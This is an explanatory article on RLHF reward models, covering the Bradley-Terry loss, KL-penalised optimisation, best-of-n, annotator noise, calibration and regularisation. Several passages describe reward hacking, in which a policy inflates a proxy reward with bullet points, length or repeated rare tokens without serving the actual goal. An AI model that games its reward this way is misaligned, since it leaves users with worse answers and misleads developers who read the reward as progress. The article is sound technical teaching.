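# What a reward model's loss says about its quality and about reward hacking

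## What is a reward model, and which loss is in question?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people are likely to prefer. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training a model toward goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to reproduce their choices. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to Atari games in 2017. OpenAI's InstructGPT made it the standard method for chat models in 2022, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

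Fitting a reward model produces a loss, a number that falls as the model's scores agree more closely with the recorded choices. The process has more than one loss, and they cover different data. Whether a low loss indicates a good reward model, and therefore a good language model at the end of the process, depends first on which loss is meant.

### From two answers to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" and two possible answers. One is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and having a quiet, dark bedroom. The other is a plan under headings, with a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, and a note that persistent trouble may deserve a clinician's attention. Both come from models that have already learned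 to answer questions. A model trained only to predict the next word might continue the prompt with more questions, so developers first fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses.

Then they collect comparisons. An annotator reads the prompt with both answers and marks the better one. Suppose she picks the plan. The dataset gains one entry containing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The entry usually omits her reasons, so it looks the same whether she valued the advice about morning light or just liked the bullet points. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The reward-model stage used about 33,000 prompts.

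The next step is to fit the reward model. *Reward Modeling*, Lambert's textbook chapter on this step, describes the usual design as a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the network's internal state at the last token into one score. Training runs both answers through the same network and adjusts it to widen the margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. It does this by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative log of the sigmoid of the margin, averaged over pairs. If the plan scores 1.2 and the single sentence 0.4, the margin is 0.8, and the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is about 69%. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. Developers commonly make a single pass over the data to limit overfitting,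 and the reward model stays frozen after that.

In the last stage the language model is called the policy, and the aim is for its answers to score highly. A copy from before this stage, called the reference policy, stays unchanged for comparison. Under reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator looks at these answers during training. The policy may well answer the sleep prompt with something unlike either of the original answers, and the reward model will still score it.

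Developers usually limit how far the policy can move. Their measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Writing π for the policy, π₀ for the reference policy, x for the prompt and y for an answer:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability. If each answer the policy writes is ten times as probable under π as under π₀, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The standard objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β penalizes drift from π₀ more heavily. The report on Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a language model for business use, states the objective in this form. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026)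 expresses the same trade-off as a fixed limit on the KL divergence.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact solution to the penalised problem, in which the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where r is the reward. In the sleep example, the plan scores 0.8 higher than the single sentence, so optimisation with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the plan over the single sentence by 2.2. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e⁸, or close to 3,000. A weak penalty therefore turns a modest difference in score into near certainty, even when the reward model is wrong about the difference.

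### Best-of-n and its KL formula

A reward model can also steer answers without any further training of the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This selection amounts to a new policy, and the literature commonly puts its divergence from the reference policy at

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For one random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average log of that density over the selected answers, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

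| n | KL by the formula, in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

So the number of samples needed grows far faster than the divergence. The formula assumes, however, that the n answers are all different. Beirami and colleagues proved that it gives an upper bound on the true divergence. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one with a higher reward than the other. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also proved that if no single answer has probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It therefore works well at moderate n for paragraph-long answers, where δ is tiny, but is of little use for yes-or-no answers.

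KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation in reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

The policy is trained to raise a proxy reward, which stands in for the gold reward, the trusted score of what people actually want. Aouad and colleagues define the gold reward as a quantity that encodes human preferences and that nobody ever observes directly. To study it, researchers use a larger reward model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, fitted proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to those labels, and held back 10% of the comparisons to compute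 validation loss. Researchers can then compute the gold reward of any answer, though it is only as good as the larger model.

Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but a higher proxy reward no longer means better performance on the actual goal.

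Reward hacking, or exploitation, occurs when the policy gains proxy reward through features that do not serve the intended goal. In the sleep example, a reward model might have learned from many similar choices that headings and bullet points go with preferred answers. A policy could then add them to every answer, even when one word would do. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Aouad and colleagues, like many writers, treat reward hacking and overoptimisation as synonyms, but the distinction is useful because a policy can learn useless formatting and better advice in the same run. Its gold reward may still be rising while part of its proxy reward already comes from exploitation.

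### Four curves that are easy to confuse

A developer who monitors the whole process sees at least four curves, and in conversation people may call two or three of them "the loss".

| Curve | Data behind it | Can the policy affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's training loss | The comparisons used to fit the reward model | No, if the comparison set is fixed |
| Reward model's validation loss | Held-out comparisons, normally from the same source | No, if the comparison set is fixed |
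| Policy's average proxy reward | The policy's own answers, scored by the frozen reward model | Yes; training exists to raise it |
| Policy optimiser's loss | Answers with their rewards and their probabilities under the policy | Yes |

The policy optimiser's loss causes the most confusion because it also depends on the reward model and appears during training. Its meaning varies with the algorithm. Cohere used Contrastive Policy Gradient, which takes several answers to one prompt, subtracts β log(π/π₀) from each answer's reward, and penalises the squared differences between the results. This loss would be zero if the penalised reward were equal for every possible answer, which happens when the policy has the exponential form given above. A loss of zero would therefore mean that the policy had become the best possible one for the proxy and had been fitted to any faults in the proxy.

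A reward model's loss is a function of the model's parameters and a set of labelled comparisons. When the comparison set is fixed, both are in place before policy training begins and neither changes afterwards, so recomputing the validation loss at the end of the run would give the same number as at the start. If two policies are trained against the same reward model, and one ends up giving sound advice about sleep while the other produces a wall of bullet points, the reward model's loss is the same for both. **The loss therefore cannot measure what the policy does later**, and at most, it could help predict it.

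The average proxy reward does change with the policy, but it rises whether the policy is actually improving or exploiting the reward model. None of the four curves measures the gold reward.

Some training schemes don't keep the comparison set fixed. In the loop of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model kept training alongside the agent, on fresh comparisons of the agent's behaviour. Cohere repeatedly generated answers from its newest checkpoints, scored them, built preference pairs from the scores and retrained its models. An earlier policy therefore helps to determine the data on which a later reward model trains, and the loss can rise or fall for that reason alone. Even so, the loss covers only answers in labelled pairs and doesn't reflect what the policy learns after the latest round. Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and applies a pairwise loss to the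 policy itself, so changing the policy directly changes the loss.

### Pairwise reward models in current practice

Reward models trained on comparisons were once the main source of reward and are now one of several. For mathematics and code, developers prefer to use a checkable reward where possible, which a program computes by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, and says it is used mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. In his account, the final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, combined checkable rewards on reasoning problems with preference reward models for general use.

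*Command A* describes a similar split. Cohere trained separate specialist models and merged them, using checkable rewards for mathematics and code and preference pairs for safety and multilingual work. It also fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model, which it used for online preference learning, evaluation and data filtering. Such a reward model can therefore influence the finished system at several points besides the final reinforcement learning, and the policy's reward curve would show only some of that influence.

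For open-ended tasks, a third option has become more common, in which a language model grades the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a version that uses a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and the judgements are combined into one number. This method can be used on tasks without a known solution, but it depends heavily on the grader. Comparisons by people can still be used. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses pairwise preference data to train both the model that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it, and rewards them when the judge's verdict matches the recorded choice.

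A grader trained this way need not have a Bradley-Terry loss, but the point about timing still applies to many such graders. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its grader before the policy stage, on sampled answers that several frontier models have scored. It rewards the grader for valid formatting and for agreement with those models' median credit on each criterion. If the grader then stays fixed, its training figures, like a pairwise reward model's loss, do not reflect the later policy.

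## What does the Bradley-Terry loss measure?

The Bradley-Terry loss measures how well a reward model's score differences predict the recorded choices. It depends on which answer the reward model scores higher, how large the score difference is, and how much the annotators disagree. These can vary separately, so two reward models with the same loss can differ a great deal in quality.

### Deriving the loss

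Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s. It gives each competitor a positive strength p, and competitor i beats competitor j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as exp(r) gives

P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ is the sigmoid function. In a reward model the competitors are two answers to one prompt, and r is the score.

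Suppose a dataset has N pairs with margins m₁ to m_N. If the choices are independent, the model gives the whole record the probability σ(m₁) × σ(m₂) × … × σ(m_N). Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign and dividing by N gives the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log σ(mₖ) = (1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−mₖ))

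Minimising the loss maximises the average log-probability, which Lambert points out is a different objective from maximising the average probability. A model that gives two recorded choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average probability than one that gives 0.45 to both, but its loss is worse (1.20 against 0.80) because the logarithm heavily penalises the confident mistake.

| Margin | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Slope of the loss |
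|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | −0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | −0.047 |

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin m is −(1 − σ(m)), which is minus the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer. By the chain rule, the gradient for the network's parameters is that slope times the difference between the gradients of the two scores. A pair that the model gets badly wrong therefore has a weight of nearly 1 in the gradient, and a pair at margin 3 has a weight of about 1/20. The slope never reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers the loss on a correctly ranked pair. When the model ranks a pair incorrectly, the loss grows almost linearly with the size of the margin, since the loss at −m equals m plus the loss at m.

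Reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per competitor than most uses of the Bradley-Terry model. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts it with a public chatbot arena, where 130 language models met in over 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. An answer in a preference dataset typically appears in one comparison. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons, but a preference dataset with N answers often has only N/2. A reward model gets around this shortage by computing scores from features of the text, which lets it score answers that nobody has compared. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences.

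Developers sometimes alter the formula, which changes what the loss value means. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to rate how much better the preferred answer was, from 1 (slightly) to 3 (much). They trained reward models with the ordinary loss and with two variants, one that subtracts this rating from the margin inside the sigmoid and one that multiplies the loss by it. For a pair with margin 2 and rating 3, the ordinary loss is 0.127, the subtracted version is 1.313, and the multiplied version is 0.381, although the reward model's scores are the same each time. The multiplied version produced the best reward model when they trained from scratch. Lambert reports that Meta used the subtracted version for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3, where the gains had diminished.

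### Disagreement and the noise floor

No reward model can predict a choice better than the annotators' own consistency allows. To see how much of the loss comes from this, take one pair and let p be the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first answer. If the reward model predicts q, the expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Adding and subtracting the same expression with p in place of q inside the logarithms splits it in two:

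expected loss = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

D(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

H is the entropy of the label, which does not depend on the reward model. The average of H over all pairs is the noise floor. D is the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

If each label matches the majority view with probability 0.75, the lowest achievable expected loss is H(0.75), or 0.562. A reward model that reaches this floor agrees with the majority on every pair, but its ranking accuracy against the individual labels is only 75%. A second reward model that predicts the majority's choice with probability 0.95 on every pair has an expected loss of 0.787. That is worse than the 0.693 of a model that gives both answers equal scores, even though the second model also ranks every pair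 as the majority does.

Estimating the floor from agreement between annotators requires some care. Suppose that two annotators agree on 73% of pairs. It is tempting to put 0.73 into the entropy formula, which gives 0.58, but 73% is the rate at which two noisy labels match each other. If each matches the majority view with probability a, independently, they agree when both match it or both miss it:

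a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73, so a = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1))/2 ≈ 0.84

The floor is then H(0.84), or about 0.44. A developer who assumed the floor was 0.58 would consider a validation loss of 0.57 excellent, even though it could in principle fall by another 0.13.

This calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally noisy. Annotators would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%, and the floor would then be 0.54 × 0.693, or 0.37. Entropy is a concave function of the disagreement rate, so these two cases give the highest and lowest possible floors for 73% agreement, 0.44 and 0.37.

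Filtering the comparisons also changes the floor. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements for most pairs and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart, and then dropped pairs whose average rounded to no preference, about 22% of the samples. Kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Kappa is not a rate of agreement, so it cannot be used in the formula above, but the filtered dataset must have a much lower floor than the raw one. Removing outlying judgements and removing hard pairs both contribute to the reduction. A low loss on the remaining pairs is therefore no evidence of how well the reward model judges the close calls that were removed.

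### Shifting and stretching the scores

The loss depends only on the score difference within each pair, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves it unchanged. For example, a reward model could add 50 points to every answer about sleep and none to answers about tax without changing its loss. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better. A single score is also not the probability that an answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a separate calibration step before using scores to route requests or block unsafe answers.

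The per-prompt constants do little harm in optimisation. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and the constant cancels in the exponential formula for the optimal policy. But the comparisons don't show how much each prompt matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this with two sets of preferences that agree on the better answer to every prompt but weight the prompts differently. Both sets produce identical comparison data, so any training method would return the same policy for both. If the available policies trade quality on one prompt against quality on another, that policy can be wrong for one of the sets.

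Sun and colleagues tested comparisons between answers to different prompts, which would fix the prompts' constants relative to one another. These comparisons improved best-of-n results, mostly when two answers to the same prompt were very similar. However, the labels came from a gold reward model, which can compare an answer about sleep with one about tax far more easily than a person can.

Multiplying all the scores by a positive number, by contrast, changes the loss but not the rankings. Suppose two reward models are tested on ten pairs.

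| Reward model | Margins | Ranking accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine at 0.2, one at −0.2 | 90% | 0.618 |
| B | Seven at 3, three at −0.5 | 70% | 0.326 |
| A, with scores multiplied by ten | Nine at 2, one at −2 | 90% | 0.327 |

B has a much lower loss than A, though it makes three times as many mistakes. Most of A's loss comes from the small gaps between its scores, and multiplying the scores by ten nearly halves the loss without changing any rankings. The best multiplier for A is about 11, which makes its predicted probability match its 90% accuracy and brings the loss to 0.325. B is already close to its best scale. With both models at their best scales, the losses are almost the same, even though the accuracies are 20 points apart. B's loss is low despite its mistakes because its score gaps are large on the pairs it gets right and small on the ones it gets wrong.

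The loss limits the share of wrongly ranked pairs, but only loosely. Each wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least 0.693, so the share of errors cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. A loss of 0.326 guarantees an accuracy of only 53%, and a loss of 0.1 guarantees about 86%. Accuracy limits the loss even less. A reward model with perfect accuracy can have any loss below 0.693, and a single confident mistake can make the loss of an otherwise accurate model arbitrarily high.

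### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make the predicted choice. Among pairs for which it predicts 80%, annotators should prefer the favoured answer about 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by value and averages the gaps between each bin's average prediction and its observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size. *RewardUQ* (2026) computes it with every pair entered in both orders and the label reversed in the second. If each pair were entered only with the winner first, the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin.

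If the ten-pair pattern held over a large dataset, A would be badly underconfident, because it predicts 55% and is right 90% of the time, a calibration error of 0.35. The multiplication raises its prediction to 88% and reduces the error to 0.02. B's error is 0.22, mainly because it favours the wrong answer every time it predicts 62%. The rescaled A is more accurate and better calibrated than B, but its loss is slightly higher. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a low loss either, since a reward model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answer is better.

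In practice, better-calibrated reward models tend to be more accurate. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four answers. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities and found that better-calibrated models usually had higher benchmark scores. The correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints. They suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in mathematics because one small error can make an answer completely wrong. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows the same tendency on the original RewardBench. A baseline had an accuracy of 69.6% and a calibration error of 26.7%, while the best of the paper's own reward models, which assign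 probabilities to quality ratings, had an accuracy of 90.9% and a calibration error of 5.2%.

These benchmark figures are harder to interpret when a reward model learned from noisy human choices. If only 75% of annotators choose the better answer, a well-fitted model should give that answer a 75% chance of being chosen. On a benchmark with carefully verified labels, the better answer always wins, so the same model would look underconfident. Its calibration error there would partly measure the difference between the two sets of labels. Thies and colleagues leave the question of how poor calibration affects later language model training to future work.

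### Cycles and divided annotators

The entropy calculation gives the lowest possible loss for a model that can set the probability for each pair independently. A Bradley-Terry reward model cannot do this, because the margins between its scores must add up. If it scores answer A 1 point above B and B 1 point above C, then it scores A 2 points above C. It must then predict a 73% chance that A is preferred to B, 73% for B over C, and 88% for A over C. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this dependence on transitive preferences among the model's limits, along with the lack of ties and the reduction of all qualities to one number.

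Cycles are the extreme case. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.75. The three margins around the cycle must sum to zero. Since the expected loss is a convex function of the margin, the best fit makes all three margins zero, and the loss is 0.693. The label entropy is only 0.562, and no scoring of the answers can remove the difference of 0.131. If everyone agreed on the cycle, the entropy would be zero, but the best loss would still be 0.693. A high loss may therefore reflect predictable preferences that do not fit on a single scale, in which case more data or a larger network would not lower it.

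Annotators can produce such a cycle as a group even if each one is perfectly consistent. Suppose one ranks the answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the answers cannot get its loss below 0.693. If the annotator's identity were also an input, the loss could be close to zero, so what counts as noise depends on the model's inputs.

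Systematic differences between annotators are harder to notice when they don't create a cycle. Suppose that 70% of annotators always prefer short answers to a certain kind of question and 30% always prefer long ones. The expected loss cannot fall below 0.611, the same limit as if every annotator preferred short answers but made a mistake 30% of the time. The reward model gives the short answer a lead of 0.85 in both cases. That lead is a reasonable summary of a shared preference with occasional mistakes, but when annotators are split, it matches no individual's preference, and a policy trained hard on the score will learn to write short answers for everyone. Thies and colleagues cite one remedy, by Halpern and colleagues (2025), who train several reward functions so that their combined predictions match the split among annotators.

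### Order and the size of score differences

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to put answers in the right order but does not need accurate probabilities, because its purpose is to help find the best answer. They call this order consistency, meaning that the learned reward of one answer exceeds that of another whenever its true reward does. Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition, so the preference probabilities may be wrong and selecting the highest-scoring answer will still give the same result. On this view, much of the loss is irrelevant to that purpose because it depends on the size of the margins.

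They therefore tried a simpler objective, training a classifier to predict from each answer alone whether it won or lost its comparison. The classifier's output before conversion to a probability serves as the score. Over more than 12,000 runs, with six base models and simulated annotators, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry reward models, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. So a reward model doesn't need the Bradley-Terry form to be useful, at least for best-of-n with 500 answers, the use they tested. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, and they limit the theoretical claim to sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits, a related class of decision problems.

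Reinforcement learning uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference policy and have scores of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Raising the middle score to 1.9 preserves the order, but the probabilities become 7%, 44% and 49%. Multiplying β by a constant would compensate for multiplying all the scores by that constant, but no choice of β can undo a change like this one, which changes the gaps between scores by different factors.

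Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with a perfect ranking can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to write. Methods such as PPO learn from the differences between the scores of different answers to a prompt. The researchers measure these differences as reward variance, which equals half the average squared score difference between two answers drawn from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

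Razin and colleagues tested this by squeezing a gold reward's scores together without changing their order. The squeezed version still ranked every pair correctly. Yet over a few passes through the prompts, training with it raised the gold reward more slowly than training with learned reward models that ranked only about 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. All the rewards had the same overall scale, so the result isn't due to a difference in units. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which agrees with Sun and colleagues. Whether accuracy predicts the quality of trained policies in general is a separate empirical question.

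The size of score differences matters, then, but the Bradley-Terry loss measures it unevenly. A margin reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other, so correcting a typing error, which nearly everyone will favor, may earn a larger margin than an important improvement on which people are divided. The loss also constrains large margins only weakly. In Sun and colleagues' theory, the bound on the error in a score difference grows as preferences approach unanimity. If 99.9% of people prefer one answer and the reward model predicts 99%, its margin is 4.6 instead of 6.9, but the expected loss rises by less than 0.007. With β = 0.1, the same error changes the odds between the two answers under the optimal policy by a factor of about ten billion.

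## Why does the loss start near 0.693, and how can it fall below its starting value with regularisation on?

A reward model that gives both answers in a pair the same score has a margin of zero. It predicts the recorded choice with probability σ(0) = 1/2, so its loss is −log(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.693. A new reward model starts near this value whatever the dataset or the size of the network, because its scoring layer has not yet learned anything about preferences. (Direct preference optimisation also starts at ln 2, because the policy and its reference copy are identical at first.)

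Many developers add regularisation, which discourages extreme fits through a penalty, a change of labels or a restriction on training. A penalty can only add to the loss, but in almost any successful training run the total still falls below its starting value, even when the penalty is very strong.

### Where the curve starts

The scoring layer, or head, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's final internal state. PPO predicts future reward with a value head, which has the same shape as a reward head. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises starting a value head with small random weights or zeros. In a reward head, zero weights make every score zero, so the loss is exactly ln 2 on every pair. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a case study of training on summaries, instead uses random weights with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(d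 + 1), where d is the number of dimensions in the internal state.

Random weights give the two answers slightly different scores, which raises the expected loss. Near a margin of zero,

log(1 + exp(−m)) = ln 2 − m/2 + m²/8 − …

A random head is as likely to score the rejected answer higher as the preferred one, so the m/2 term averages to zero over many random heads. The m² term is never negative, so it raises the average. The expected starting loss is therefore about ln 2 plus one eighth of the margin's variance. If the margin's standard deviation is 0.5, the expected loss is about 0.693 + 0.031 = 0.724. Under the initialisation above, the variance is roughly the average squared difference per dimension between the two answers' internal states, so a standard deviation of 0.5 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.5 in each dimension.

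A particular random head can start below ln 2 if its margins happen to be positive on average. But reversing the sign of all its weights turns every margin m into −m, and the losses at m and −m always add up to at least 2 ln 2. So if a head starts below ln 2, the same head with reversed weights starts above ln 2 by at least as much.

Multiplying all the scores by a positive number close to zero would lower the loss from 0.724 to about 0.693 (ln 2) without changing any rankings, so the first 0.03 of a fall may involve no learning about preferences. For the ordinary loss, falling below ln 2 is more informative than falling below the starting value. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average margin. An average loss below ln 2 therefore means that the average margin is positive. On the training pairs, however, a network can achieve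 this by memorising labels, even random ones.

Logging can hide the true starting value. The documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, defines the logged loss as an average over the last logging interval. By default, the interval is ten steps and the first step isn't logged separately, so the first point on the curve already includes the effect of several updates. In an older version of the documentation, the default interval was 500 steps, long enough to hide the start completely.

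The first logged loss is also noisy because it averages only 80 pairs, from ten steps at the default batch of eight pairs on a single device. If the margins have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average loss is about 0.03, as large as the random-head correction. TRL can evaluate the model before the first update, which would show the starting validation loss, but this option is off by default.

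TRL also logs ranking accuracy and the average margin, which help distinguish shrinking scores from learning. If the loss falls from 0.724 to 0.693 while accuracy stays near 50%, the scores have probably just shrunk. These starting values don't apply when a developer continues training an existing reward model, because the starting loss then depends on how well that model already fits the data.

### Why a penalty does not stop the fall

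The simplest case is a quadratic penalty on the distance from the starting point. Writing θ for the model's parameters, θ₀ for their starting values and L for the preference loss, the total is

J(θ) = L(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is λ(θ − θ₀), which is zero at the start. The gradient of the total at that point is therefore just the gradient of the preference loss, g.

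A small step against g takes the parameters from θ₀ to θ₀ − ηg. To a first approximation, this step lowers the preference loss by η‖g‖² and raises the penalty by (λ/2)η²‖g‖². Halving η halves the drop in preference loss but quarters the penalty, so the drop exceeds the penalty when η is small enough. More exactly, if the curvature of L along the step is at most K, any step with η below 2/(K + λ) lowers the total loss. A larger λ reduces the possible improvement, but never to zero.

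The argument needs g to be nonzero. For a head that starts at zero, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −1/2 on every pair, so

g = −½ × the average of (features of the preferred answer − features of the rejected answer)

where the features are the numbers in the final internal state. This gradient is zero only if preferred and rejected answers have exactly the same average in every dimension. If annotators tended to pick longer answers, and length affected any of the features, that would normally be enough to make g nonzero. In a finite dataset, coincidence would usually be enough too.

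Consider a reward model with one weight, w, and one feature, which is always exactly 1 higher in the preferred answer. The margin is then w on every pair, and the total with a penalty centred on w = 0 is

J(w) = log(1 + exp(−w)) + (λ/2)w²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(1 + exp(w)) = λw, which is easy to solve numerically.

| λ | Best w | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Preference loss | Total with penalty |
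|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% | 0.178 | 0.312 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.513 | 0.593 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 51% | 0.669 | 0.681 |

All three totals are below 0.693. Without a penalty, w would grow without limit and the loss would approach zero. With λ = 1,000, the total still falls, but only by about 0.0001, which is too little to see on a normal training curve.

The exception is a penalty with a sharp corner at the starting weight of zero, such as λ|w|. Its slope jumps from −λ to λ there, so even a tiny move adds a penalty proportional to its size. The preference loss initially falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit of w. If λ is at least 0.5, the penalty rises at least as fast, so the best weight stays at zero and the total stays at 0.693. With λ = 0.4, the best weight is 0.405 and the total is 0.673. With many features, each weight's threshold is half the average difference between preferred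 and rejected answers in that feature, so the penalty can hold some weights at zero while others move.

The proof shows that a small enough step lowers the total, but real training uses steps of a fixed size on small batches. A step can overshoot if the learning rate is too high, and the logged loss may rise for a while with or without regularisation.

### How common regularisers change the logged loss

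Most regularisers in use differ from this quadratic penalty, and some never appear in the logged loss. The starting values in the table below assume that every answer initially scores zero. The last column gives the lowest value a network could reach on its training pairs if it could score each answer freely and the recorded choices didn't contradict each other. Real runs usually stop well above these limits, and on held-out pairs the noise floor also applies.

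| Method | What the logged loss contains | Start | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty centred on the start | Preference loss plus penalty | 0.693 | Depends on λ |
| Weight decay in AdamW | Preference loss only | 0.693 | No fixed value above zero |
| Score centring | Preference loss plus penalty | 0.693 | Zero for separate pairs, higher for rankings |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | Loss against 90/10 targets | 0.693 | 0.325 |
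| Soft labels | Loss against the annotators' split | 0.693 | Average entropy of the split |
| Required margin of 1 | Loss after subtracting 1 from the margin | 1.313 | Zero |
| Dropout | Preference loss with parts of the network switched off | 0.693 | Zero |
| Early stopping | Preference loss | 0.693 | Wherever training stops |

Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero. AdamW, the default optimiser in TRL, does this outside the loss by multiplying the weights by a number slightly below 1 at each step. An older version of Hugging Face's TRL code computes the training loss as the average negative log-sigmoid of the margin, with no term for the size of the weights. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.01, the weights shrink by one part in a million per step, or about 1% over 10,000 steps. Weight decay is therefore unlikely to be the reason if a random head's loss falls quickly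 from 0.724 to 0.693. The preference loss already penalises random margins through its m²/8 term.

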